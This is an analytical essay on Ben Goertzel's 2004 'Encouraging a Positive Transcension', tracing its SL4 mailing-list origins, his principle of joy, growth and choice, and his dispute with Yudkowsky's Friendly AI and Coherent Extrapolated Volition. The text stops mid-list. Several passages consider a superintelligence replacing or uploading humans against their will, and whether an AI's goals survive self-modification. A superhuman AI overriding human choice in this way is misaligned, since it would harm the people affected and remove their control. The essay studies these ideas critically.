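# Ben Goertzel's 2004 essay "Encouraging a Positive Transcension"

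## The essay, its setting and the idea of a Transcension

Ben Goertzel's *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004) is a long essay on how people might steer the arrival of superhuman artificial intelligence towards a good outcome. Goertzel, an American AI researcher, dated it 17 February 2004 and published it in Dynamical Psychology, his online journal. He uses "Transcension" to mean a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind that technology brings about, whether quickly or slowly. He asks what would make such a change good, which values might survive it, and whether people should pursue it directly or first build a machine to delay it. He is concerned with the long-term future of the whole universe, not just humanity, and calls his conclusions "uncertain, but bold".

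### Goertzel, SL4 and the Singularity Institute

Goertzel was himself trying to build the kind of machine he wrote about. He received a doctorate in mathematics from Temple University in 1989, according to his curriculum vitae (Goertzel, 2021), and an older résumé lists eight years of teaching in university departments of mathematics, computer science and psychology. From 1997 to 2000 he worked at Webmind Inc. There, according to *The Webmind AI Engine* (Goertzel, 2001), he and his colleagues turned an incomplete mathematical design for a thinking machine into a detailed software design and wrote much of the code. By 2004 he was developing a successor, Novamente, in which many semi-autonomous software agents work on a shared store of knowledge. The aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to think across domains as humans do, or better.

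Goertzel hosted Dynamical Psychology on his own website, but it also published other writers, including a version of John Stewart's *Future Psychological Evolution* in 2001. The essay's informal style suits such a venue. Goertzel thinks aloud, thanks the people who argued with him and admits to being deliberately outrageous in places.

Much of the arguing took place on SL4, a mailing list that Eliezer Yudkowsky ran for discussing radical future technology. He was also research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, published three months after Goertzel's essay, Tyler Emerson (2004) listed $8,200 in major gifts for March and April and asked donors to match up to $10,000 towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. SIAI was tiny,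 but it meant to produce the world's first AGI. It had two confirmed members of a development team and a policy of not starting any project that might endanger humanity until it had proof that the result would be good for everyone.

Yudkowsky called his programme Friendly AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined the term as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans, including systems far beyond the human level. The hard case, in his view, was a "hard takeoff", in which an AI that can rewrite its own code goes from near-human to superhuman intelligence within hours or minutes. Nobody would then have time to correct a mistake in its goals, so the goals would have to be right beforehand.

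Goertzel and Yudkowsky were colleagues of a sort as well as opponents. The opening pages of *Creating Friendly AI* include Goertzel's praise for it as the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in many years. Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) for a book Goertzel was editing with Cassio Pennachin. They had disagreed from early on about how fast an AI's intelligence would grow. In an October 2000 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2000) reported that Goertzel pictured an AI whose intelligence grows slowly inside a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped either to change his mind or to get him to agree that designers should prepare for rapid growth anyway.

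By 2002 Goertzel had come to consider a hard takeoff plausible enough to make the morality of AGI more urgent, though he noted that believers' guesses at how long it would take ranged from minutes to years. In May 2003 he told SL4 that the key division in its debates was between people who found a hard takeoff reasonably likely and people who expected true AI to come gradually. Bill Hibbard (2003), another participant, quoted the remark in his reply. The term is still loosely defined, and in the Alignment Forum's *AI takeoff* entry a hard takeoff can take minutes, days or months.

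### From list posts to essay

The essay took shape quickly, and the SL4 archive preserves some of the steps. In *Ethical theories*, a message of 31 January, Goertzel (2004) asked whether anyone knew of an ethical theory built like Imre Lakatos's philosophy of science. Lakatos held that one cannot fairly judge a scientific hypothesis in isolation. One should instead judge the whole research programme it belongs to, by whether the programme keeps making surprising predictions that come true and absorbs new data without contrived adjustments. Goertzel wanted similar tests for whole ethical systems, based on how they grow and change rather than on a list of rules that every good system must contain.

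Goertzel considered three possible signs of a good ethical system. It might go together with progressive science, win support in free and open discussion, and help the person who holds it to grow psychologically. He hoped for "something more interesting". The ethics of superhuman AI had prompted his thinking, he explained. He assumed that such an AI would develop an ethical system unlike any human one, and he wanted a way to tell the good ones from the bad.

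Three days later, most of the essay's framework was in place. In a reply on 3 February, Rafal Smigrodzki (2004) quoted Goertzel's new distinction between specific rules ("don't kill people"), ethical systems that generate such rules, and abstract principles about what is desirable in the universe. His reply also mentions "joyous growth" and a "Buddha AI", so both phrases were in use on the list two weeks before the essay appeared.

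Goertzel then showed drafts to several people and changed the text in response. Philip Sutton objected that he had left out the value of preserving what already exists, and Goertzel added a passage on it. The novelist Damien Broderick corrected Goertzel's reading of one of Broderick's books. Yudkowsky felt that the draft did not do his theory justice, so Goertzel instead criticised a substitute theory that he devised himself, based on "humaneness", or roughly what humans at their best wish they were. Goertzel also credits conversations with friends and with other SL4 members, including Jef Allbright, Michael Vassar and a poster who went by Metaqualia.

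### Transcension and Singularity

Goertzel assumes that science and technology will keep advancing broadly and ever faster, and that enough progress will make possible what he calls "radical futurist" technologies: AGI, molecular nanotechnology (building things to order at the scale of molecules), drugs that greatly extend human life, and the genetic engineering of wildly novel organisms. He thinks both assumptions are highly likely to hold, but grants that either could fail. Unknown physical limits might rule the technologies out, or humanity might bomb itself back to Stone Age technology.

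These are close to the assumptions behind the Singularity, which Goertzel traces to the writer Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence soon, and compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. Goertzel describes a Singularity as an acceleration in which new inventions arrive faster and faster, until people have no time to learn to use one before the next appears. In his account, AI systems then take over most of the inventing, and progress outpaces human understanding.

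A Transcension requires only a fundamental change in life and mind, however fast technology advances. Goertzel says that it could come about with linear or even logarithmic progress, and the arithmetic supports him. Suppose that the change requires technology to reach some level L. If technology improves as the logarithm of elapsed time, each equal gain takes longer than the one before, but the curve has no ceiling and reaches L after e^L units of time. That wait may be enormous, but it is finite. Only progress that stops, or levels off for good below L, would prevent a Transcension. Goertzel assumes that progress will keep accelerating, which a Singularity requires but a Transcension does not.

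Goertzel illustrates the difference between a Transcension and a Singularity with a Transcension 10,000 years away. It would be as deep a change as a Singularity, but nobody alive today would particularly need to worry about it. If the Singularity idea is right, the change is near and people should start worrying. Goertzel considers a Singularity extremely likely. In 2002 he wrote that current trends, if they held, pointed to some time around 2040 to 2060.

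The essay mixes two separate questions, how fast the change happens and how soon it comes. For example, ten thousand years of slow progress could end in a single decade of rapid change. What Goertzel says about good and bad outcomes applies at any speed and any date, as he claims. But his practical advice, to begin research and public education at once, makes sense only if the change is close.

Goertzel used a second word, "Transcension", because he wanted to stress experience, whereas SIAI's definition of the Singularity was about intelligence. That definition, given in Emerson's bulletin, was the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. It didn't mention speed, so a Singularity in that sense could be slow too. Goertzel treats the technologies only as enablers. He is interested in a change in the "order of being" comparable to the one that turned the experience of proto-human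 animals into human experience, with language, civilisation and rational thought. Evolution might need millions of years for another such step, and technology might bring one about much sooner.

Goertzel says he borrowed the word "Transcension" from Broderick's novel *Transcension* (2002) and from the futurist John Smart, who had used it in a 2002 work on why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. Broderick told him that, as far as Broderick knew, Anders Sandberg was the first to use it systematically among transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond human biological limits. In the novel, the Transcension is a single event in which the AI that rules the Earth decides that maintaining human lives no longer fits its other goals, and uploads everybody into digital form before moving on to a different order of being. Goertzel uses the word more broadly and would count that event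 as one part of a longer Transcension. His later text *What Is Cosmism?* has a section headed "Singularity, Transcension and All That".

### When is it worth steering?

Whether anyone should try to shape a Transcension depends on how much the route affects the destination. Goertzel calls this one of the great unknowns and offers three possibilities:

1. There are many different post-Transcension states, and choices made now affect which one comes about.
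2. Whatever people do now, mind and reality settle into the same basic state.
3. Humans who achieve a Transcension enter a domain that plenty of other minds already occupy, and the way they got there makes no significant difference to it.

Goertzel says he has no idea how likely each of these possibilities is, but they call for different decisions. If all paths end in the same state, people only need to ask whether that state is better than a future without any Transcension. They should bring it about if it is better and try to prevent it if it is worse. The same holds if other minds have already settled what the final state is like. People have reason to seek one kind of Transcension and avoid another only if there are several possible final states, some better than a future without a Transcension and some worse. In that case, it is worth studying what would raise the odds of a good one.

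The rest of the essay assumes possibility 1. When Goertzel introduces the question of how to encourage a positive outcome, he mistakenly makes it conditional on "Option 3", which in his numbering is the case where the human approach has no significant effect. His argument needs option 1, and the wrong number may be left over from a draft that listed the options in a different order.

Goertzel cannot estimate the likelihood of possibility 1, but even a modest chance of it is enough to justify trying to steer the Transcension, unless delay is itself very harmful. Steering could matter a great deal if the destination is open, and if the destination is fixed, the only harm is the wasted effort and any delay. Goertzel does not spell this out, but without some such reasoning it would be hard to see why he builds nearly the whole essay on this one possibility.

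Goertzel may also dismiss possibility 3 too quickly. He considers only the effect newcomers would have on the domain. Even if they cannot change a domain full of older and greater minds, it could still matter to them whether they arrive intact, willingly, or at all.

### The 2002 essay on AI morality

People can influence how a Transcension turns out only if the outcome is still open and something they do now has effects that last through the change. Goertzel thinks the values of the first AGI systems are the most likely way for this to happen. This raises the question of whether those values would last as the AI repeatedly rewrote itself, which he had taken up two years before the essay.

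In a May essay on AI morality, Goertzel (2002) asked which moral systems are likely to survive among AGIs, and how to build an AGI that acts on the one its makers prefer. He separated basic values from derived ones. For example, nearly all humans value human life, but they derive very different rules about abortion and capital punishment from it. He proposed that minds tend towards a structure he calls a "dual network", a hierarchy interwoven with a web of sideways links. Elements higher in the hierarchy are more abstract and have more control over those below them. He argued that a value system with this structure is more likely to survive repeated self-modification than one with something concrete at the top.

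This was already an argument against Friendly AI. Goertzel read Yudkowsky as making "be good to humans" the top goal, with more general aims, such as creating new ideas, as subgoals. He thought a self-modifying AI would soon overturn this hierarchy. He proposed wiring in the most abstract values and teaching the rest. He considered values easy to wire in if a program can measure them mathematically, such as the creation and diversity of patterns. He considered life and the happiness of other beings hard to wire in, since a young AI has no concept of either and must learn them from experience. He thought these harder values would have "at least a prayer of survival" if the right abstract values ranked above them.

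Goertzel acknowledged that all this was intuition, because no AGI existed to test it on. The closest thing to evidence in the 2002 essay points, if anything, the other way. He had thought that an AI could derive self-preservation from more general values, without having it as a basic one. But his team's early prototypes needed an explicit goal of keeping themselves healthy, so that they would immediately treat using up all the available memory as bad. He suggested that designers might remove this goal once the system had matured.

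The 2004 essay keeps the link between abstraction and survival but changes the values at the top. Growth, which Goertzel defines as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns, comes from the easy list. Happiness had been on the hard list, and he still has no definition of it that a machine could use. He nonetheless includes it with growth and choice in the principle that he wants to guide the whole process.

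Goertzel argues that humanity will almost inevitably cease to be the leading intelligence on Earth, and that the values people build into AGI may help determine whether what follows is good. He wants rapid but careful research on modest AGI systems first, and then a choice between two kinds of AI. He tentatively prefers a self-improving AI devoted to joy, growth and choice over a stable AI guardian that restrains dangerous technology.

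## Joy, growth and choice as a standard for the far future

To steer a Transcension, people need a way to tell a good one from a bad one. Goertzel thinks this standard must be abstract enough to apply to minds and societies unlike any human ones, yet definite enough to be useful. He sets aside value systems that condemn a Transcension outright. He proposes the Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth: "Maximize happiness, growth and choice".

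Goertzel does not claim to prove the principle of joy, growth and choice. People can judge rules by ethical systems, and ethical systems by abstract principles, but they cannot derive those principles by reasoning alone, because reasoning starts from premises and the principles are themselves premises. David Hume attributed such ultimate choices to human nature, and Buddhists attribute them to a "higher self" that recognises its connection with everything else. Goertzel thinks both are partly right, and adds that some principles persuade people because they are universal attractors, patterns that tend to arise in many different complex systems. In practice, he mostly tests a principle by imagining the universe it would lead to and asking whether anyone would want it.

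### From happiness to choice

Goertzel's standard combines three proposals from other people, which he collected in *ethics, joyous growth, etc*, an SL4 message of 2 February (Goertzel, 2004). Jef Allbright had suggested growth, and a poster called Curzio an abundance of "positive qualia" (pleasant conscious experiences). The philosopher Jürgen Habermas wanted individuals to be able to choose which ethical systems to live by.

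Goertzel adds joy, growth and choice to his standard one at a time. He begins with Cosmic Hedonism, the view that we should maximize total happiness in the cosmos. He thinks a Cosmic Hedonist who lacks a definition of happiness can first set out to discover what it is. His main objection, which would hold even with a perfect definition, is that the happiest possible universe might be a "single massive wave of universal orgasmic joy" in which mind, intelligence, life and humanity no longer exist. He calls this the problem of the "universal orgasm".

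Goertzel associates a future of perfect bliss with the SL4 poster Metaqualia, whom he counts among the futurists less concerned about the fate of human life. Near the end of the essay he writes that "Metaqualia's eternal orgasm doesn't appeal to me so much", although he likes enjoying himself. This is a statement of taste, and because he thinks reason cannot settle ultimate principles, he has little else to offer against a convinced hedonist, who can reply that a universe of perfect bliss lacks nothing of value.

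Some hedonists do defend that universe. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) presents a case for "utilitronium", hypothetical matter that produces the most intense bliss possible. It argues that people rarely complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long, or regret losing their sense of personal identity while it lasts. Probably no one would want something far more intense to stop either, if it were available indefinitely. But this shows only that a mind in that state would not want to leave it, and Goertzel's objection is to the loss of everything else.

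Goertzel's Principle of Joyous Growth is "Maximize happiness but also maximize growth", where growth means the increase of pattern in the universe. He adds growth to rule out a constant scream of ecstasy, which contains none. A universal orgasm would satisfy the principle only if it involved ever more pattern.

Joyous Growth discourages monotony, but it does not secure the mind and intelligence whose loss had troubled Goertzel. He concedes that one cannot always maximize two quantities at once and must in practice maximize a weighted average of them. If growth has a small enough weight, a sufficiently intense scream of joy can still score highest. The patterns that grow also need not belong to minds. In Goertzel's February message, growth could take place in "the sentient and unsentient parts of the world", so a universe of mindless bliss and ever more intricate crystals might score well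 on both joy and growth.

Joyous Growth doesn't guarantee humanity's survival either. Humans are far from maximally happy, and Goertzel writes that "we are basically begging to be transcended". On its own, Joyous Growth is consistent with painlessly annihilating unhappy or unproductive minds and replacing them with better ones. He seems to have recognized this only gradually. In the February message he called Friendly AI "basically compatible" with Joyous Growth and told readers they could add freedom and diversity "if you want". Two weeks later he described Joyous Growth as "definitively un-Friendly". By then he had made choice a third value and dropped diversity from the formula.

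Choice means that sentient beings should be free to decide their own destiny, even if they prefer unhappiness or stagnation. Goertzel admits that the word is as much a "can of worms" as happiness. He refers readers to Daniel Dennett's *Freedom Evolves* (2003) for an account of free will that he finds mostly convincing, although he rejects Dennett's reductionist view of consciousness.

### How far choice protects anyone

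Goertzel says that free choice for all is "not an absolute commandment", because beings sometimes want incompatible things. When they do, he sides with the one whose choice will lead to greater universal happiness and growth. Beyond this rule, the standard needs weights for joy, growth and choice, which Goertzel doesn't provide.

An example, not Goertzel's own, shows how much depends on them. Suppose that in one possible future a human community carries on much as it is, and in another, happier and more creative minds replace it against its will. Each future gets a score out of ten for each value.

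| Future | Joy | Growth | Choice | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved human community | 4 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Replacement by other minds | 8 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |

Equal weights favour replacement, while giving choice half of the total weight favours the community. If joy and growth share the remaining weight equally, the result changes once choice has more than 11/27 of the total, or about 41%. Two people could therefore accept Voluntary Joyous Growth and still disagree about whether to keep the human race, and the principle would not settle their disagreement. Goertzel says that some may find this complexity unfortunate, while others may think it makes the principle more "subtle, intricate and fascinating". But the weights are a large part of the principle's content for anyone planning to build a machine on it.

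The ten-point scale also favors the human community. Growth has no obvious limit, and total happiness may not have one either, but a human community can lose only a limited amount of choice. If choice counts for half of the total, replacement overtakes the community's score of 6 once replacement's joy and growth scores add up to more than 22, for instance 12 and 11. A heavier weight on choice raises that threshold, but if joy and growth scores can rise without limit, only giving choice absolute priority would ensure that the community still ranks above replacement.

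The rule for conflicts protects the humans even less. Suppose the humans want to stay as they are and the other minds want to use the humans' matter for something else. Because this is a conflict of wills, only happiness and growth count under the rule. The replacement scores 17 on those two values and the community scores 6, so the replacement wins no matter how much weight choice had in the average.

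Elsewhere Goertzel is more reassuring, writing that under Voluntary Joyous Growth the choices of individual humans "will still be respected and figured into the equation", and that the principle does not favour extinguishing beings without their permission. But a choice that only figures in an equation can be outweighed, and he does not explain why his own rule for conflicts would not override one person's refusal. As he states it, the value of choice makes replacing people harder to justify but does not give them a veto.

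### Putting choice or humanity first

Ranking choice above joy and growth is one way to strengthen the protection of humans. Under what Goertzel calls Joyous Growth Biased Voluntarism, minds get what they choose wherever possible, and joy and growth matter only when choices conflict. He presents this as more explicitly friendly to humans. The gain is limited, because joy and growth would still decide conflicts over physical matter, and he expects such conflicts to be frequent in a finite universe.

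The two principles differ most clearly where there is no conflict. Goertzel imagines that all minds decide to play video games, each alone in a separate simulated world. Everyone then has as much choice as possible and no one interferes with anyone else, so joy and growth play no part in the decision, even if the players stay unhappy and stagnant forever. He counts this against the choice-first version and prefers the "greater flexibility" of Voluntary Joyous Growth.

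It's not clear what that flexibility would allow. Goertzel introduced choice as the freedom to prefer unhappiness or stagnation, and the players are exercising that freedom. If Voluntary Joyous Growth leads to a different result, then joy and growth must sometimes override the choices of minds that harm nobody. Perhaps an AI would only try to persuade the players to come out, but Goertzel doesn't say. At the end of the essay he says he is strongly inclined towards both the choice-first version and pure Joyous Growth, so he evidently hadn't decided how much choice should count.

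Human Preservationism, a more extreme position, would require the human race to survive the Transcension even if every human wanted to become something else. Goertzel knows of no serious transhumanist who believes this, since transhumanists tend to prize freedom, but he finds it consistent because one can want vastly superhuman minds to exist and still insist that humans remain. He finds Cautious Developmentalism, which keeps human life roughly as it is while research proceeds slowly, somewhat more appealing.

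In the February message Goertzel had described a similar rival, the "Principle of Human Stability", which calls for preserving the current human way of life as closely as possible. He compared the difference between it and Joyous Growth to that between witchcraft and science. Each has its own overriding goal, and criteria for judging ethical systems make sense only relative to such a goal.

Philip Sutton's objection to the draft was also about preserving what already exists. Goertzel named this value "Nostalgia" and replied that it isn't very important to him. He is attached to his family, Jimi Hendrix CDs, Haruki Murakami novels and Saturday mornings in bed, among other things, but he sees no intrinsic value in maintaining the past. He cares about having the choice to keep these things if they contribute to his happiness. He also thinks the universe is big enough for both Growth and Nostalgia.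 They would conflict only in a "full" universe, where every piece of mass-energy belonged to a pattern that some sentient being wanted to keep. In that case he would choose Growth.

This reply protects only what somebody cares about. An ecosystem that no sentient being values could be destroyed immediately, and Sutton's objection seems to be that existing things deserve some protection whether or not anyone values them. Goertzel also expects the conflict to come later than his principle implies. Someone who is maximizing growth has a reason to use every available piece of matter, including the Earth, long before the rest of the universe is full. Empty space elsewhere reduces the share of possible growth given up by leaving the Earth alone, but some growth is still lost.

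### Does compassion follow?

Goertzel seriously considered including compassion, which he calls "the root of all ethics" in a sense, but he wanted a minimal set of principles and thinks the other values produce it. He argues that beings who respect one another's choices and want to spread joy and growth will be good to one another, because kindness is generally an effective way to get others to contribute to joy and growth. Valuing choice also gives them a reason to help an unhappy mind flourish instead of dissolving it.

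He supports this with an argument from evolution. Humans survive better in groups than alone. In a small tribe, being kind to the other members keeps them alive and healthy, which improves each individual's own chances, whether or not the members are related. Natural selection therefore favours compassion. Goertzel claims only that a moderate level of compassion would emerge, both in tribes and under Voluntary Joyous Growth, not the absolute compassion of Buddha or Mother Teresa.

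Both arguments assume that others are useful. Members of a tribe can return a favour, but a superintelligence might get nothing from humans that it could not produce better itself. Goertzel comes close to this difficulty when he discusses large societies such as modern America. He says that people there have less direct incentive to be kind, and that a population of purely rational actors might never evolve much compassion. He answers that without compassion such a society would collapse into anarchy and then form tribes, where compassion would evolve again. This may be right about humans, who depend on one another, but it gives no reason to think that a mind with no need of humans would suffer for treating them badly.

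A better argument for compassion starts from joy. Anyone who wants more joy throughout the universe already cares to some extent whether others are happy. But caring about the total amount of joy doesn't mean caring about any particular being. If the matter that makes up one being could support a happier mind, replacing that being would raise the total. Only the value of choice counts against the replacement, so whether compassion follows for the beings who most need it depends on the same unstated weights.

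### Smigrodzki's rule of acceptance

In his SL4 message of 3 February, Rafal Smigrodzki complained that people were mostly judging ethical systems as tools for goals "that suit our fancy", such as joyous growth. He wanted the discussion to start with a metaethics, a way of evaluating ethical systems that did not depend on the evaluator's own desires.

Smigrodzki modeled his ethical rule on science. Goertzel had cited a dictum of the philosopher Karl Popper, roughly that scientists should create conjectures with greater empirical support than earlier ones. The dictum applies to scientific theories on any subject. Smigrodzki preferred "Create conjectures that come true", and proposed "Formulate rules which will be accepted" as its ethical counterpart. Goertzel words this in the essay as "Find rules that will be accepted".

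Smigrodzki called the approach "predictive ethics". Just as scientists predict what will happen, a predictive ethicist predicts what people or other sentient beings will come to regard as right. In his view, one ethical system is better than another if its rules gain wide and stable acceptance. He thought this let him reject pleasant but unworkable ideas, such as giving unlimited resources to everyone who asks. It also led him to "volitionism", the idea that the best rules come from careful analysis of what sentient beings want and how their wills interact with the physical world.

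Goertzel argues that this almost contentless rule comes very close to his own principle. His derivation has four steps:

1. Only minds with wills can accept or reject rules, so there must be a community of such minds.
2. On one understanding of happiness, a mind is happy when it determines enough of its destiny by free choice. Rules that the community accepts therefore make it happy.
3. Minds often accept rules that are bad for them even by their own standards, out of ignorance, stupidity or self-delusion. The community's knowledge, intelligence and self-awareness should therefore keep increasing.
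4. One sign of increasing knowledge is a series of progressive research programmes in Lakatos's sense.

The result contains choice, happiness and growth, although the growth is now in the minds of the community rather than in the universe at large. The third step comes from a worry Goertzel had raised on 31 January, when he suggested that Habermas, who would judge an ethical system by whether people freely agree to it, underestimates how readily people delude themselves and each other.

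Goertzel grants that his version may be "fleshier than Smigrodzki would desire", and it does add a lot. Smigrodzki's rule is about predicting acceptance, and Goertzel's first step adds a duty to create or maintain a community that can accept things. The second and third steps are also in tension, because one relies on free choice making minds happy and the other on free minds often choosing badly. And if happiness consists of having enough free choice, it's hard to see how anyone could freely choose to be unhappy, which Voluntary Joyous Growth was supposed to permit.

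Acceptance may also protect choice less than Goertzel supposes. Smigrodzki noted that a rule can be rejected through "the physical disappearance of those who follow such rules". By that measure, a conqueror's rules could count as widely accepted once the dissenters were dead.

After reading Goertzel's discussion, Smigrodzki produced an even more abstract version. As Goertzel paraphrases it, one should create goals together with rules that will achieve them, perhaps with as few side effects as possible. This version does not require anyone's acceptance. For example (not one Goertzel gives), the goal of wiping out a minority language would qualify if it came with effective rules. Goertzel's own example is a rational and consistent system that most sentient beings would reject, though various psychopaths have tried to put it into practice. Such a system would satisfy the second version but not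 the first. He concludes that the first version implicitly depended on choice through the word "accepted".

Voluntary Joyous Growth might not do well under the first version either. Goertzel acknowledges that it fits modern urban American ethics better than the ethics of Arabia, China or the Mbuti pygmies, and that he is projecting his own culture onto the future. He defends it by saying that America and similar places are doing most of the work towards a Transcension, so perhaps it makes sense that they have the philosophies best suited to one. That might explain why the people building AI find such values attractive, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to accept them.

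### Later versions of the three values

Goertzel returned to these values in a later paper, *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, which used "Joy, Growth and Freedom" to say what Friendly AI might mean. He credited the idea to a 2006 work of his. A Friendly AI would promote individual and collective human joy and growth while respecting the autonomy of human choice. Limiting joy and growth to humans removes the case for replacing people with happier minds of another kind, but it also abandons his 2004 aim of a standard that covers all minds.

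In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Goertzel (2010) made these values part of Cosmism, by which he means a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos. Its first recommendation is "pursuing joy, growth and freedom for oneself and all beings", and one chapter of the book is titled "Joy, Growth and Choice". He repeats that nobody can prove such a value system correct and that people may adopt it or not.

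In 2004 Goertzel hoped that Voluntary Joyous Growth would survive the Transcension and guide what came after. In his later manifesto he expects Cosmism to help people through the change, but says that sufficiently advanced minds may find it as silly as every other "legacy human" philosophy, and he doubts that he would mourn it.

In March 2011 Goertzel admitted that he had never had a "really crisp philosophical explanation" of why joy, growth and choice were the basic values. He offered one in *Joy, Growth and Choice (revisited, hopefully clarified)* (2011), on his blog The Multiverse According to Ben. He defined growth as the change from present possibility into future actuality, as when a seed becomes a plant. Choice is the change from future possibility into present actuality, as when only one of the many plants the seed could have become takes shape. He thought growth without choice might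 produce an undifferentiated mass of everything, which choice pares down to interesting structures. He gave no comparable definition of joy, writing that it "just is". He considered adding a fourth value, reflection, or the "appearance of the whole within the part", but decided that growth would bring it about anyway.

In this account, choice no longer requires a person. Goertzel treats human free will as one form of choice, and in his example the "choices" come from a seed interacting with its environment. A universe in which other minds replaced humanity against its will would contain plenty of choice in this sense, because one of many possible futures would have become actual. Only the 2004 meaning, in which sentient beings decide their own destiny, protects people.

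## The dispute with Friendly AI and the discussion on the SL4 list

Yudkowsky wanted to derive an AI's goals from humanity, while Goertzel wanted principles that would suit any mind. Goertzel thought human ideals were too hard to define and too often mistaken, and he doubted that an AI would keep them once it began rewriting itself. His essay is the main source for how the two argued over the draft, so this account of the argument gives only his side.

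### Humaneness and "Humane AI"

In Goertzel's summary of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, a Friendly AI has a "shaper network", a set of internal causes that help to produce its highest goals, with altruism as a prominent part. Yudkowsky did not mean to make an AI benevolent with a single command.

Yudkowsky also used the word "humaneness" for what he wanted to preserve. In a passage Goertzel quotes, he points out that Hitler was a human monster, not an inhuman one, and that people remember Gandhi for being humane, not for being human. Human nature includes empathy and a sense of fairness, but also a tribalism that has done great damage. Yudkowsky valued human nature as raw material from which people could become better.

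After Yudkowsky complained about the draft, Goertzel discussed the theory with him but still wasn't sure that he fully understood it. He called his substitute for it "Humane AI" and acknowledged that Friendly AI might have answers to some of the problems he found. But one section later he blurred the two, stating as his "essential complaint against Yudkowsky's Friendly AI theory" that no AI could go on believing in humaneness while radically improving itself. The names were similar anyway, and in May 2004 Emerson's bulletin described SIAI as a community for "humane AI research".

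A Humane AI accepts an ethical system to the extent that the system agrees with humaneness. Goertzel suggests measuring this by how good the average person would judge the system to be after careful thought and discussion. One difficulty is that people's wishes conflict. Different ways of combining them may give different results, so someone has to choose a method.

The other difficulty is that most people may agree on something bad. Goertzel's example is belief in God, which he thinks the vast majority of humans consider a good and important part of human nature. It would then count as humane, because it is part of both what people are and what they wish to be. Goertzel finds some valuable spiritual intuitions in this belief but considers it ethically undesirable, and he feels responsible for keeping it out of any AGI unless nothing else valuable can be achieved without it. He admits that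 this may seem "bizarrely egomaniacal", but notes in his defence that most people once accepted slavery.

This example shows only what people approve of now, whereas Goertzel's own definition depends on what they would approve of after careful discussion. He partly acknowledges this, saying that enough deliberation might have turned people against slavery. But he considers freeing humanity from its collective delusions a very large task, and he knows of no political institution that could manage it. An AGI might, but it would need some goals to start with. He hypothesizes that an AGI guided by Voluntary Joyous Growth would do more for human wisdom than one that began with human nature as it is.

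He adds that such an AGI would create a Humane AI anyway if that made humans happier, helped them grow and was what they chose. But Voluntary Joyous Growth counts joy and growth throughout the universe, so the AGI could decide against a Humane AI that met all three conditions if the same resources would produce more joy and growth elsewhere.

### Extrapolating what people would want

Three months after the essay, Yudkowsky set out a new version of his aim in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were closer to the people they wished to be. It should then act on those wishes where they agree.

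Yudkowsky explains "volition" with two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His volition is box B, despite his decision to ask for box A, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Harder cases need more guesswork, so Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of how far to trust the result. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, "muddle" is how much they contradict each other, and "distance" is how hard they would be to explain to the person's present self.

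Yudkowsky's proposal would weigh people's wishes by strength and clarity as well as number. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, and it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Before he finished the document, he had demoted the rules about agreement to possible later additions, and he warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

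Yudkowsky presents the proposal as an update to Friendly AI theory. He never mentions Goertzel and is not replying to him. The questions he answers came from other people, including Philip Sutton, who had also commented on Goertzel's draft.

Still, one of Yudkowsky's complaints applies well to Goertzel's proposal. Yudkowsky writes that everyone has "Four Great Moral Principles" to program into an AI, and no one asks what happens if the principles are wrong. He compares human psychology to a sum of hundreds of drives and argues that even if programmers could copy ten of them into an AI, people would be horrified wherever its actions ignored the rest. Goertzel has three principles, and one of them, Choice, gives people some protection against a mistake in the other two. But he describes no way to replace the principles once a superintelligence is acting on them. His safeguard is the research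 and public discussion he wants before anyone builds such a machine.

Extrapolation deals with belief in God better than averaging does. Whether God exists is a question of fact, so people who knew more would presumably come closer to the right answer, whatever it is. Yudkowsky also gives an example of something good in a religious outlook outlasting the belief. Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. He eventually learns that no such beings exist, but his wish to be free of hatred grows stronger.

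Goertzel had considered asking what wiser humans would wish, but objected that defining "wiser" requires a standard beyond what humans are or wish they were. Yudkowsky answered a similar question from Samantha Atkins by suggesting that one first ask what people would call wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, and then ask the question again of people who are wiser by that definition. This avoids the circularity of asking what people would call wisdom if they were wiser.

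This avoids the circle, but the programmers must still decide a good deal, including how far to extrapolate and whose wishes to include. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions may lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own standard. He says he can live with that as long as the result is a "Nice Place to Live". Goertzel's worry about choosing a method therefore still applies, but the method no longer has to be perfect if people's extrapolated wishes can rewrite it.

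Goertzel and Yudkowsky would disagree if well-informed, thoughtful people continued to value faith, because Goertzel would still want to keep it out of the AI. Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give al-Qaeda members who were building a superintelligence and feared getting it wrong. He would not want them to build their own convictions into it, so he does not build in his. Goertzel's plan to exclude belief in God fails this test, since he would hardly welcome a believer's plan to exclude atheism. The plan is also hard to reconcile with his hope, at the end of the essay, that a broad group of people will choose the guiding principle.

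Because Yudkowsky's proposal is neutral, if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, which he calls "a real possibility". He won't add a list of rights to prevent this, because he expects he would get some of them wrong. Instead he suggests that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome before the AI acts, with the power to switch it off but not to edit it.

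### Do abstract principles last longer?

Goertzel's main argument against humaneness is that an AI would not keep it, whether or not it is good. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI that repeatedly rewrites itself will keep some of its goals and lose others.
2. The more abstract a principle is, the more likely it is to survive.
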